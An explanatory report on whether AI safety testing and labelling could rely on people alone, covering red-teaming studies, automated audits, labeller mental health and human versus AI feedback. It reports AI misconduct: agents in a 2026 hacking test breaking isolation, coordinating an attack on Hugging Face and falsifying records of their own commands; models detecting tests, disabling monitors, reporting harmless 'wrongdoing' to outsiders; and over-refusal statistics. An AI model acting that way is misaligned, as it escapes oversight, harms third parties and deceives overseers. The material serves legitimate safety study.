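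Two studies from 2022 show what people and models each contribute, though both tested models that are now very old.

For the human study, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two replies, which gave two chances to find a failure, and chose the more harmful one. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks and afterwards rated about 35% of their own attacks successful. At ten attacks an hour, the work would have taken at most about 3,900 hours.

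The most common attack topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest or otherwise unethical behaviour, and bullying. Attacks involving child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common. This probably reflects what crowdworkers thought of, or were willing to discuss, rather than where the models were weakest. The researchers had told them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. Attempts to elicit non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating, succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such harm is subtler.

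People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers checked each of 1,000 attacks, and their agreement with the attacker had a κ of only 0.32, or 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success or failure. Some apparent successes were not real, such as private addresses the model had invented. For requests about explosives or illegal drugs, the researchers could not tell whether crowdworkers knew enough to judge the answers. A developer that relies on human red-teamers therefore needs a second judgement of many results, sometimes from a specialist.

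The other study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), used a model to write the attacks. The model generated 500,000 questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Even at one minute per question, people would have needed more than 8,000 hours to write all 500,000. The researchers could usually set up a test for a new kind of behaviour in a few minutes by changing the attacking model's instructions.

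Because they had asked so many questions, Perez and colleagues could also average over the replies, and they found that the chatbot discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. They also caught it repeating private training data and giving out real phone numbers as if they were its own. A crowdworker might notice the phone numbers, but probably not a small difference between groups that only shows up over thousands of replies.

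The attacks became less varied as they became more effective. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the attacker, more than 40% of its questions got offensive replies, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. The attacker was repeating itself, much like a crowdworker filling in a template. A developer that counted only successful attacks would have thought this attacker much better, although it had mostly found the same fault many times.

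People and models also provoked the chatbot differently. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. The model found more cases in which the chatbot was offensive without much provocation. Perez and colleagues concluded that the methods were complementary and warned that their classifier could miss whole types of failure. That warning applies to any automated test in which a model decides what counts as harm.

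### Two thousand people attacking at once

The competition is the best evidence that people can attack models on a very large scale. In 30 days in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the rules of agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed in every type of scenario. The prize pool was $171,800, less than ten cents per attempt. If an attempt took five minutes on average, the participants did about 150,000 hours of work, as much as 940 full-time testers would do in four weeks.

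So a ban's supporters can reasonably say that human red-teaming can be done on a large scale, but it is less clear that it could become routine. Participants worked partly for interest and reputation, and might lose enthusiasm if every developer ran a competition for every new model version. Developers would also have to give thousands of strangers access to unreleased models. They did this to some extent in 2025, when several of the models were not yet public, but they might be more reluctant with a model that can help with serious cyberattacks.

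The attempts were also spread thinly across 968 combinations of 22 models and the organisers' 44 scenarios, with an average of about 1,860 attempts per combination. By the 3/p rule, that would be enough to detect a failure rate of roughly 1 in 620 in a given combination if the attempts were independent. The attempts were not independent, because some prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* identifies clusters of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several scenarios and models.

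AI systems judged each submission first, and human experts reviewed submissions only on appeal. Reading 1.8 million attempts at one minute each would take 30,000 hours, so a competition judged entirely by people would need nearly 190 full-time judges for a month, or it would have to return results more slowly. Slower results would also hurt the attackers, who used immediate feedback to refine their attacks.

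On the other hand, attacks from such a competition keep some of their value afterwards. The organisers built a test set of 4,700 successful attacks, many of which also worked on models outside the competition. Under the middle reading, a developer could reuse human attacks like these to test new models, and even train on them if people wrote the correct replies. However, an AI judge chose which attacks to keep, so people would have to redo that selection. The developer would also have to stop participants from secretly using a chatbot, as it would with labellers.

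### Automated audits

The competition's organisers had decided in advance which rules the agents should not break. Developers also want to find behaviour that no attacker asks for, such as an agent deceiving its user or disabling a monitor to finish a task. To do this, a tester has to build a believable situation, play the people in it and supply the output of every tool the agent uses, which is slow by hand. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates much of this work.

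Petri begins with a short instruction from a person, for example to play a hospital administrator and see whether the model switches off a monitoring system. An auditor model then creates the setting, talks to the model under test, and simulates the tool results. It can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, so that researchers can read the most worrying transcripts first. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to recreate in about 15 minutes an experiment that had taken them more than an afternoon to build by hand.

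Anthropic's first published trial was a pilot that tested 14 models on 111 instructions. Five auditor models each ran every instruction, which gave 555 transcripts per tested model and 7,770 in all. Transcripts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens. If they averaged 20,000 tokens, a person would need about an hour to read each one carefully, or roughly 7,800 hours for the set. Creating the conversations would take much longer.

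Repetition also let the researchers look for causes. They had noticed that models acting as agents in a fictional company sometimes reported its wrongdoing to outsiders. They changed one detail at a time and found that this depended on how much freedom the model had and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models reported the company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. A human tester might have come across one such case, but running enough variations to explain it would have been tedious.

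Anthropic acknowledges that Petri still needed people to supply ideas, because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. The judge model could miss subtle misconduct and flag harmless behaviour, and GPT-5 as a judge rated some of OpenAI's own models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic therefore recommends that people check a sample of the transcripts, and says that Petri does not replace careful human review.

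The most serious weakness of testing with auditor models is that the model being tested may realise it is in a test and behave better than usual. Auditor models wrote in a recognisable style. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Human testers have an advantage because they don't have to imitate human users, but they may still reveal the test by inventing an implausible company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat.

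Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder to recognise. Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicions of being tested suggest that test recognition remains a problem.

Anthropic says that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 system cards for Claude and Astra also describe red-teaming by people. People provide most of the new ideas and specialist judgement, which are the hardest part to automate, while models turn each idea into hundreds of variations and do the first review of the results. A developer limited to human testers would lose the repetitions that make rare failures visible.

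### When the system under test is a group of agents

All the estimates so far assume that a tester can read what the model did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many had found a way to communicate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

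The messages were a smaller part of the evidence than the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI also supplied. Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long. At a careful reading speed of 20,000 tokens an hour, reading one million tokens takes 50 hours. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, which is probably too low, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or four weeks' work for about 400 people. Three investigators could have read about three transcripts in six eight-hour days.

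Sampling would help with some questions. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, so ten of their transcripts chosen at random would almost certainly include a participant. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. If there were 30,000, the 700 attackers were about 2.3% of them, and by the 3/p rule a reader would need around 130 transcripts to be 95% sure of finding one. At 50 hours each, it would take about 6,400 hours just to learn that something had gone wrong.

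Ordinary software can narrow the search. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts with a simple text search for the name of the message board. That worked because investigators already knew the board existed. The agents also communicated in other places, and a search for the board's name would have missed a group that used only those.

Dividing the transcripts among hundreds of readers also makes it harder to see how the agents worked together. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, other agents passed parts of them on, and each transcript recorded only one participant's share. A reader with a single transcript might see an agent test a harmless-looking file without knowing how the others would use it. The readers would have to compare notes constantly, and METR found individual messages hard to interpret without extensive context.

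METR's investigators instead gave most of the reading to AI agents, for about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators were unhappy with the quality of the work. One agent missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two data sets, and the agents often accepted the attackers' own account of their actions. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

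Human readers could also have been deceived. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, the agent had falsified parts of the record of its own commands. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a person would be no better than a model at spotting a more skilful forgery.

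## What the work would do to the people who label and test

People have to read a model's description of torture or child abuse to judge whether it breaks the rules. A ban that gave safety work back to people would expose more of them to disturbing material, and those who test models would have to invent some of it themselves.

### What labellers and testers read and write

The closest job that researchers have studied in any depth is content moderation, in which people decide whether posts break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. Safety labelling is usually slower, but it covers some of the same subjects, and workers in both jobs judge material produced by a stranger or a model.

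A red-teamer has to help produce harmful material. To test whether a model would help someone groom a child, the red-teamer writes what an abuser might write and reads the reply. If the model refuses, the red-teamer thinks of a more persuasive version. If it complies, the red-teamer records how harmful the answer was and starts again. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the necessary skill an "antagonistic imagination".

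Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that taking part in this way can do harm that watching doesn't. They cite studies in which US veterans who had killed people had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans, even after the researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a virtual woman, although they knew she wasn't real.

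The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on analogy. Typing a cruel message to a chatbot is very different from killing someone, and stress during an experiment is not a lasting illness. Participants in the virtual-reality study also reacted less strongly when the woman communicated only by text, and many red-teamers interact with models only by text.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

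*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for Time magazine, is the best-known account of safety labelling. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, some extremely graphic. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that could keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and out of later training data.

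Perrigo reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, so the evidence on pay is fairly strong. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Sama put take-home pay higher, at $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also covered benefits, managers and other costs.

Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were over 1,000 words long, so if the workers' figures are right, they would have had to read quickly and without much of a break.

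The evidence on mental health is weaker. Perrigo interviewed four workers, who all said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. All four found the counselling rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. These are serious self-reports, but they come from about a ninth of the team, and nobody published a clinical assessment of the rest.

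Perrigo writes that OpenAI wanted the project to help build an automatic filter because hundreds of people would have needed decades to search the original training data by hand. If the strict reading of the ban covered such filters, much of that search would fall to people like Sama's workers.

### Diagnoses in a lawsuit

Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with PTSD or other mental illnesses, according to Stockwell's CNN report, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). A law firm filed the diagnoses in December 2024 in a case against Meta, which owns Facebook, and Samasource Kenya. The case involves 185 moderators, who are claiming 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings (roughly $200 million), according to the Business & Human Rights Resource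 Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these diagnoses can't show how common illness is among moderators, because people who join a lawsuit over their mental health are more likely to be ill than colleagues who don't. The diagnoses also don't establish that Meta or Samasource was at fault, which is for the court to decide. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* draws on affidavits from 30 former workers, which are sworn but are still allegations.

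Spence and DeMarco also mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the work, and Meta's settlement of a case that accused it of failing to protect moderators. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), by the Barcelona doctors Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, is a clinical account of PTSD in one moderator. Together these cases are strong evidence that moderation can cause serious illness, but they don't show how often it does.

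### How common the harm is

To estimate how common problems are among moderators, researchers have to assess moderators who are not suing anyone. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 166 moderators, recruited mainly from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Trained interviewers also made clinical diagnoses in the American groups. The table gives the share of each group with a current problem.

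| Group | PTSD, by questionnaire | PTSD, by interview | Depression, by questionnaire | Mood disorder, by interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | 25.9% | Not assessed | 48.5% | Not assessed |
| 19 US moderators | 26.3% | 5.3% | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| 26 US data labellers and support workers | 15.4% | 0% | 30.8% | 0% |

Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. Headlines based on questionnaires may therefore overstate the number of people with the illness. But the sample is small, and one diagnosis in 19 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

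The depression results are more worrying. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. They found a history of major depression in 58% of the moderators and 27% of the comparison group. But Gauthier and colleagues did not assess anyone before they started the job, so some of the moderators may already have been depressed.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at a single company and got answers from 160 of about 200. That is an unusually high response rate, which makes it less likely that only the unhappiest people replied. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in earlier anonymous surveys. (Pendse and colleagues quote a figure of 93% from another survey. It is so far from the results of the larger research groups that it probably reflects an error or a much lower threshold.)

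Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing. A labelling job could also be better than the other work available to someone, even if it carries a real risk of depression.

### What researchers know about red-teamers

There is much less evidence on red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, but only nine of them did any red-teaming.

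Anthropic surveyed the people who reviewed its 2022 attack conversations, at first after every 100 they reviewed. Ganguli and colleagues report that the reviewers generally enjoyed the task, and one called it "so fun". This is a useful counterexample to the accounts of trauma. But the reviewers only read the attacks and didn't write them, they were answering the organisation that paid them, and anyone who hated the task could have stopped before the next survey.

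Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured red-teamers before and after a session. They recruited 20 South Koreans from regional universities, whose students and graduates are stereotyped as inferior. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce insults about people like themselves, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

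Participants' distress rose by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.08), which is a large effect for such a short session. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less highly of their group, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

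Yet 14 participants said the session had been too short, and some felt they were protecting others from the same insults. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the study did not follow participants for long. Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so a developer that recruited less carefully might see worse reactions. The study also had no comparison group doing an equally demanding but harmless task, so the effort may have caused some of the rise.

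The study also shows that good testing can conflict with testers' welfare. People who have experienced a prejudice are valuable red-teamers because they can notice subtle versions of it, but they have to provoke attacks on themselves to use that knowledge. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which more skilful red-teamers felt worse about themselves because they were good at deception and cruelty. A developer that kept its best red-teamers on the hardest subjects might be wearing out the people it most needed to keep.

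### How many people an exposure cap would require

The most obvious protection is to limit how long each person spends on disturbing material. Suppose such material takes up half of the 30,000 hours in the earlier fixed set of comparisons, and the developer caps exposure at two hours a day:

15,000 hours ÷ 2 hours a day = 7,500 worker-days

At 220 working days a year, that is a year's work for about 34 people. To finish in four weeks, the developer would need 375 people instead of the 94 needed without a cap. The cap would also quadruple the number of red-teamers needed if all of the attacks were disturbing. The 25,000 hours of testing needed to find a one-in-100,000 failure would then take 625 people four weeks, instead of 156 people.

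The cap also leaves each full-time labeller with six hours a day to fill. Across 7,500 worker-days, that adds up to 45,000 hours, but the fixed set contains only 15,000 hours of harmless comparisons. The developer would have to find another 30,000 hours of work, such as judging answers about programming, or pay for idle time. At the earlier price of $128 an hour, the idle time would cost about $3.8 million. The developer could avoid this by hiring labellers part time, but they would earn less.

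No study establishes that two hours is the right limit. Moderators in the international sample averaged three hours a day on distressing material, and those in the American sample averaged nearly five. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between hours and symptoms. They suggest that employers' existing limits may have hidden a link, since few people in either sample had very long exposure.

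Spence and DeMarco did find a link between workers' distress and how often they saw distressing material. Those who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. That might be a reason to have each person view such material one day a week instead of for two hours every day. On that schedule, the 7,500 worker-days would need about 170 people for a year, assuming 44 working weeks and the same two-hour daily cap.

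Designing a workforce around this result would be premature. Spence and DeMarco asked people how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. Part of the link could therefore come from illness raising reported exposure.

### Blurring, training and counselling

Software can make images less vivid by blurring them, removing the colour, hiding faces or muting the sound. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some trials, blurring and filters reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing them down. These tools could help people who label images and video, but they would do little for someone comparing two written answers about torture, because the labeller has to understand the words to judge them.

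Pleasant distractions may backfire. In another trial, researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

Savio and colleagues studied a more ambitious programme at the outsourcing company TaskUs, where moderators got regular paid sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score for secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering) was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout got slightly worse.

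This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The study had no comparison group without the training, only 131 of the 311 moderators had results at the last time point, and the researchers worked for TaskUs. If the most distressed people had left, the average could have stayed level while the work was harming people. TaskUs had also screened candidates, partly to avoid hiring those at risk of secondary trauma.

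Counselling has a similarly uncertain record. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, people who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no significant difference in general distress. Still, 61% said it made them feel heard or appreciated. Those who doubted its confidentiality were considerably more distressed. The doubts may not have caused the distress, but the link is a good reason to keep counsellors' records away from managers.

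Many red-teamers may not get even this. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) said that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One said that after a manager decided testing for pornography could harm men's health, women gradually took over all of it. This shifted the exposure to different people without reducing it.

Pendse and colleagues recommend that red-teamers borrow from actors, who use routines after a performance to separate themselves from a character. A red-teamer might use a separate account and chat program for attacks, then discuss with colleagues how it felt to play the attacker. These measures are cheap and sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent illness in red-teamers.

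### Pay, refusal and secrecy

Developers could also let people refuse disturbing work. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out without penalty. But most of the team earned a basic salary of about $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, so refusing it could have meant losing nearly a third of their income. A right to refuse would mean more if workers could move to other tasks at the same pay.

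Good pay doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from psychological harm. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international ones earned $30,000 or less. Yet the two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD, as measured by a questionnaire. The American sample is small, and the groups differed in many other ways, so higher pay may still have helped.

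Secrecy is a less obvious problem. In the international sample, people who had told fewer others about their job had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Labellers and red-teamers often sign confidentiality agreements, and a ban could bring both stricter agreements and the supervised offices that would stop people from secretly using AI. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may not cover workers' feelings. If so, red-teamers from different companies could support each other without revealing how they broke a model. Developers could write this exemption into their contracts at almost no cost.

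### Sexual images of children

Some tests are illegal however well a developer treats its testers. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual abuse images of children, with no general exception for testing AI. So a red-teamer can't lawfully keep prompting an image model until it produces one, and a labeller can't collect the results to rank them.

Sama's work for OpenAI shows how easily a request for data can cross this line. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images. A billing document that Perrigo reviewed records a delivery of 1,400 images, some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never meant to request that category and had not opened the images, and it blamed a miscommunication. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to the instructions after the work began. Within weeks, Sama cancelled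 all of its contracts with OpenAI.

A ban would change little here, because an automated attacker that made such images would create the same legal problem for the developer. Either way, developers have to rely on indirect measures. They can remove known abuse images from training data by matching digital fingerprints, which ordinary software can do under any reading of the ban. They can also test whether a model accepts a written request, stopping it before it generates a picture. Neither method can rule out that some innocent-looking request would produce an illegal image.

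Text is less clear-cut, and Sama's workers did label written descriptions of child abuse. Automation helps with such text because an AI judge can read thousands of passages that a person would otherwise have to read.

### Knowledge that could help build a weapon

Work on weapons mainly endangers people other than the labelers and testers. An expert who checks whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen more infectious may learn something from a correct answer, and could later leak, sell or use it. Each additional expert adds to that risk.

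Suppose each specialist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing the material, independently of the others. With 20 specialists, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. With the 175 part-time specialists in the earlier example, it is about 16%. Twenty people working ten hours a week would need 35 weeks to complete the same 7,000 hours, so the developer would have to choose between a larger risk and a long delay. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and careful vetting might make the true chance much smaller.

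The developer could also split a dangerous protocol so that no specialist saw all of it. But a step may be dangerous only in combination with another, and a specialist who saw only one of them might mark it harmless.

The extra risk may be modest for people who already know their field well, since a virologist might learn little from a protocol in her own speciality. The collected judgements could be more dangerous than anything a single specialist remembers, because a file recording which answers would work could save an attacker months of failed attempts. AI judges would produce such a file too, and a model that can identify working protocols also needs strong protection. Automation therefore reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but it doesn't remove the information a thief would want.

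### Whether automation spares people

Automation moves some exposure to other tasks, such as providing the human labels that developers use to check AI judges. If a model judged all 600,000 items in the fixed set and people checked 1% of them, the human work would fall from 30,000 hours to 300. If half of that work were disturbing and each person could do at most two hours of it a day, the disturbing part would take 75 worker-days instead of 7,500.

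The hours of human work that remain after automation could be worse, though. A developer would probably send people the cases that confused the model, along with the attacks that succeeded. Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 18,444 replies. Someone who spent a minute checking each one would have read almost nothing but offensive text for about 307 hours, whereas a human attacker also sees many harmless replies. Automation still greatly reduces total exposure, but the people who remain may need stricter caps.

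Some workers also don't want a smaller workforce. When Sama ended the OpenAI project, it told the team that it did not want to expose them to such content again. One worker recalled the team's answer: "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most of the team moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs. Sama later stopped all content moderation, which eliminated about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

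Supporters of a ban could therefore argue that it would create jobs and that the law should make those jobs safer. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body for red-teamers, modelled on actors' unions, that could bargain for recovery time and health insurance. The largest developers could afford this, since even the $3.8 million of idle time is trivial compared with their research budgets. But a rule that only required human labels would let developers buy them as cheaply as OpenAI did in 2021. To protect the workers, legislators would have to write the caps, the counselling and the right to refuse into the same law, and make them apply to outsourcing companies abroad.

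## Whether models trained by people alone would be less safe

A fair test of human-only training would train two copies of the same model on the same requests and the same number of labels, with people labelling for one copy and an AI labelling for the other. Any difference in the results would then come from the feedback. Researchers would have to count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers.

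Three published comparisons of human and AI feedback come fairly close to testing whether models trained by people alone would be less safe, although all date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are weak by today's standards. Two found that AI feedback led to fewer harmful answers than human feedback. The third found the opposite, but its human-trained model refused harmless requests far more often.

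### Harmful answers

The earliest comparison is the Constitutional AI experiment, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers and then judged pairs of new ones. Bai and colleagues started with 182,831 harmful requests, of which crowdworkers had written 42,496 and a model the rest. In the first stage, a model revised its answer to each request four times. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

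The second stage produced 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model. They also trained a baseline model on human labels for both qualities.

Crowdworkers then talked with the models and chose between their replies, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. After the first stage alone, which used rewritten answers, the AI-trained model was more harmful than the human-trained model. After the second stage it was significantly less harmful than the human-trained model, and also less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. The advantage therefore depended on the AI judgements used in the second stage.

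However, the comparison put the model trained on human labels at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues told the evaluators that, when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to an evasive one. The original labellers had no such instruction and had rewarded evasion, so the human-trained model was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. The researchers suspect that this is why its harmlessness score fell late in training. New human labels collected under the new instruction might have closed some or all of the gap, but the researchers did not collect any.

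The AI-trained model had faults too. With too much training, it became harsh or added stock reassurance to its answers. For example, when a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, but then told the user that they were "valued and worthy".

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner test at Google. They trained one reward model on the original human labels for more than 40,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, and another on labels for the same pairs from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. People judged 76% of the answers harmless after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback, compared with 64% before either. The rate of harmful answers was therefore half as high after AI feedback as after human feedback (12% against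 24%). Adjusting for the length of the answers made little difference (78% harmless after human feedback and 91% after AI feedback).

Human and AI feedback did about equally well on two other tasks, helpful conversation and summarising, so the AI labels were probably not better in general. Something about the harmlessness labels seems to have put the human-trained model at a disadvantage.

The instructions are again the most likely cause. Lee and colleagues used public data from Anthropic's earlier crowdwork, the same programme that had rewarded evasion. The two studies may therefore have found the same weakness in one batch of human labels, and they shouldn't count as two independent results. The reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels slightly less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), yet it produced the safer model. This also suggests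 that the human labels were not a reliable guide to harmlessness, since otherwise the reward model that matched them better should have produced the safer model.

Lee and colleagues also didn't report how often their harmlessness models refused reasonable requests. Some of the 12-point advantage could have come from greater caution, which would make the models less harmful but also less useful.

Their price estimate, long cited in arguments about AI feedback, was about $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. At those prices, 200,000 comparisons would cost $12,000 with AI labels or $134,000 with human ones, and either sum is trivial for a frontier developer. The prices date from 2023, apply to labels on short summaries rather than safety judgements, and leave out the cost of training annotators. The ratio matters more for safety, because a developer with a fixed budget could buy about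 eleven times as many AI labels, but neither experiment tested how much the extra labels would help.

### Over-refusal

OpenAI tested human labels under more favourable conditions in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The annotators had detailed guidelines and had spent several months labelling similar requests. For each request, an annotator collected four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer.

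For the competing method, the researchers broke their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a probability from the grader and each w is a weight. If refusing a harmless question has a weight of −2, and the grader gives a 90% probability that the answer is a refusal, the answer loses 1.8 points. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

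Members of the research team then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. The requests included 70 that the model should refuse and 283 that it should answer. The combined score is F1, or 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the first two percentages.

| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
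| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest on harmful requests. A larger automated test, with 790 unsafe requests from real users, had the same result. In that test, disallowed content appeared in about 31% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 4% from the model trained with AI-graded rules and 0.2% from the model trained on human labels.

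Mu and colleagues nevertheless present the AI-graded rules as the better method because of the combined score. That score gives needless refusals the same weight as disallowed answers, so it ranks the model without any safety training above the one trained on human labels. Equal weighting may be reasonable for a chatbot that might write something rude, but not for a model that could help make a nerve agent, where most people would accept many needless refusals to prevent one correct answer.

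The stronger argument for the rules is that developers can adjust them. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers set much larger weights by hand. The model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer harmless requests. The researchers also added the rules to a reward model that had learned from human safety labels, a combination that the middle reading of a ban would forbid. Over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points compared with the human labels alone.

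The human-trained model's caution came from the way its data was collected. The first version refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers traced this to the instructions, which asked annotators for varied answers but didn't say how often a harmless request should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests had one, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's comparisons, but this imbalance was enough to cause the refusals. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows results for the repaired version.

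A developer that used only human labels could write better instructions from the start, so human feedback doesn't have to cause over-refusal. But the developer would probably keep making similar mistakes. In another of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. Such problems may show up only after training, and the researchers found rules much quicker to correct than labels.

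### Whether a stronger model explains the gains

Part of AI feedback's success may come from the strength of the model that gives it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) notes that popular open models were fine-tuned on example answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement from the feedback step might simply reflect the use of a stronger model.

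To check, they trained several open models in different ways on the same set of requests. When the models were first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rate against a reference model by more than 10 percentage points. But a model trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no feedback step, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in GPT-4's place.

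A judge can only choose among the answers it receives, which probably explains much of this. In a simplified simulation, the researchers ranked 100 possible answers by quality. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improved the student, but it rarely produced an excellent answer for the judge to reward, so it ended up worse than a student that had copied the teacher. Similarly, in safety training, neither a person nor a model can reward a tactful refusal if the model being trained never produces one. Bai and colleagues included their rewriting stage partly for this reason.

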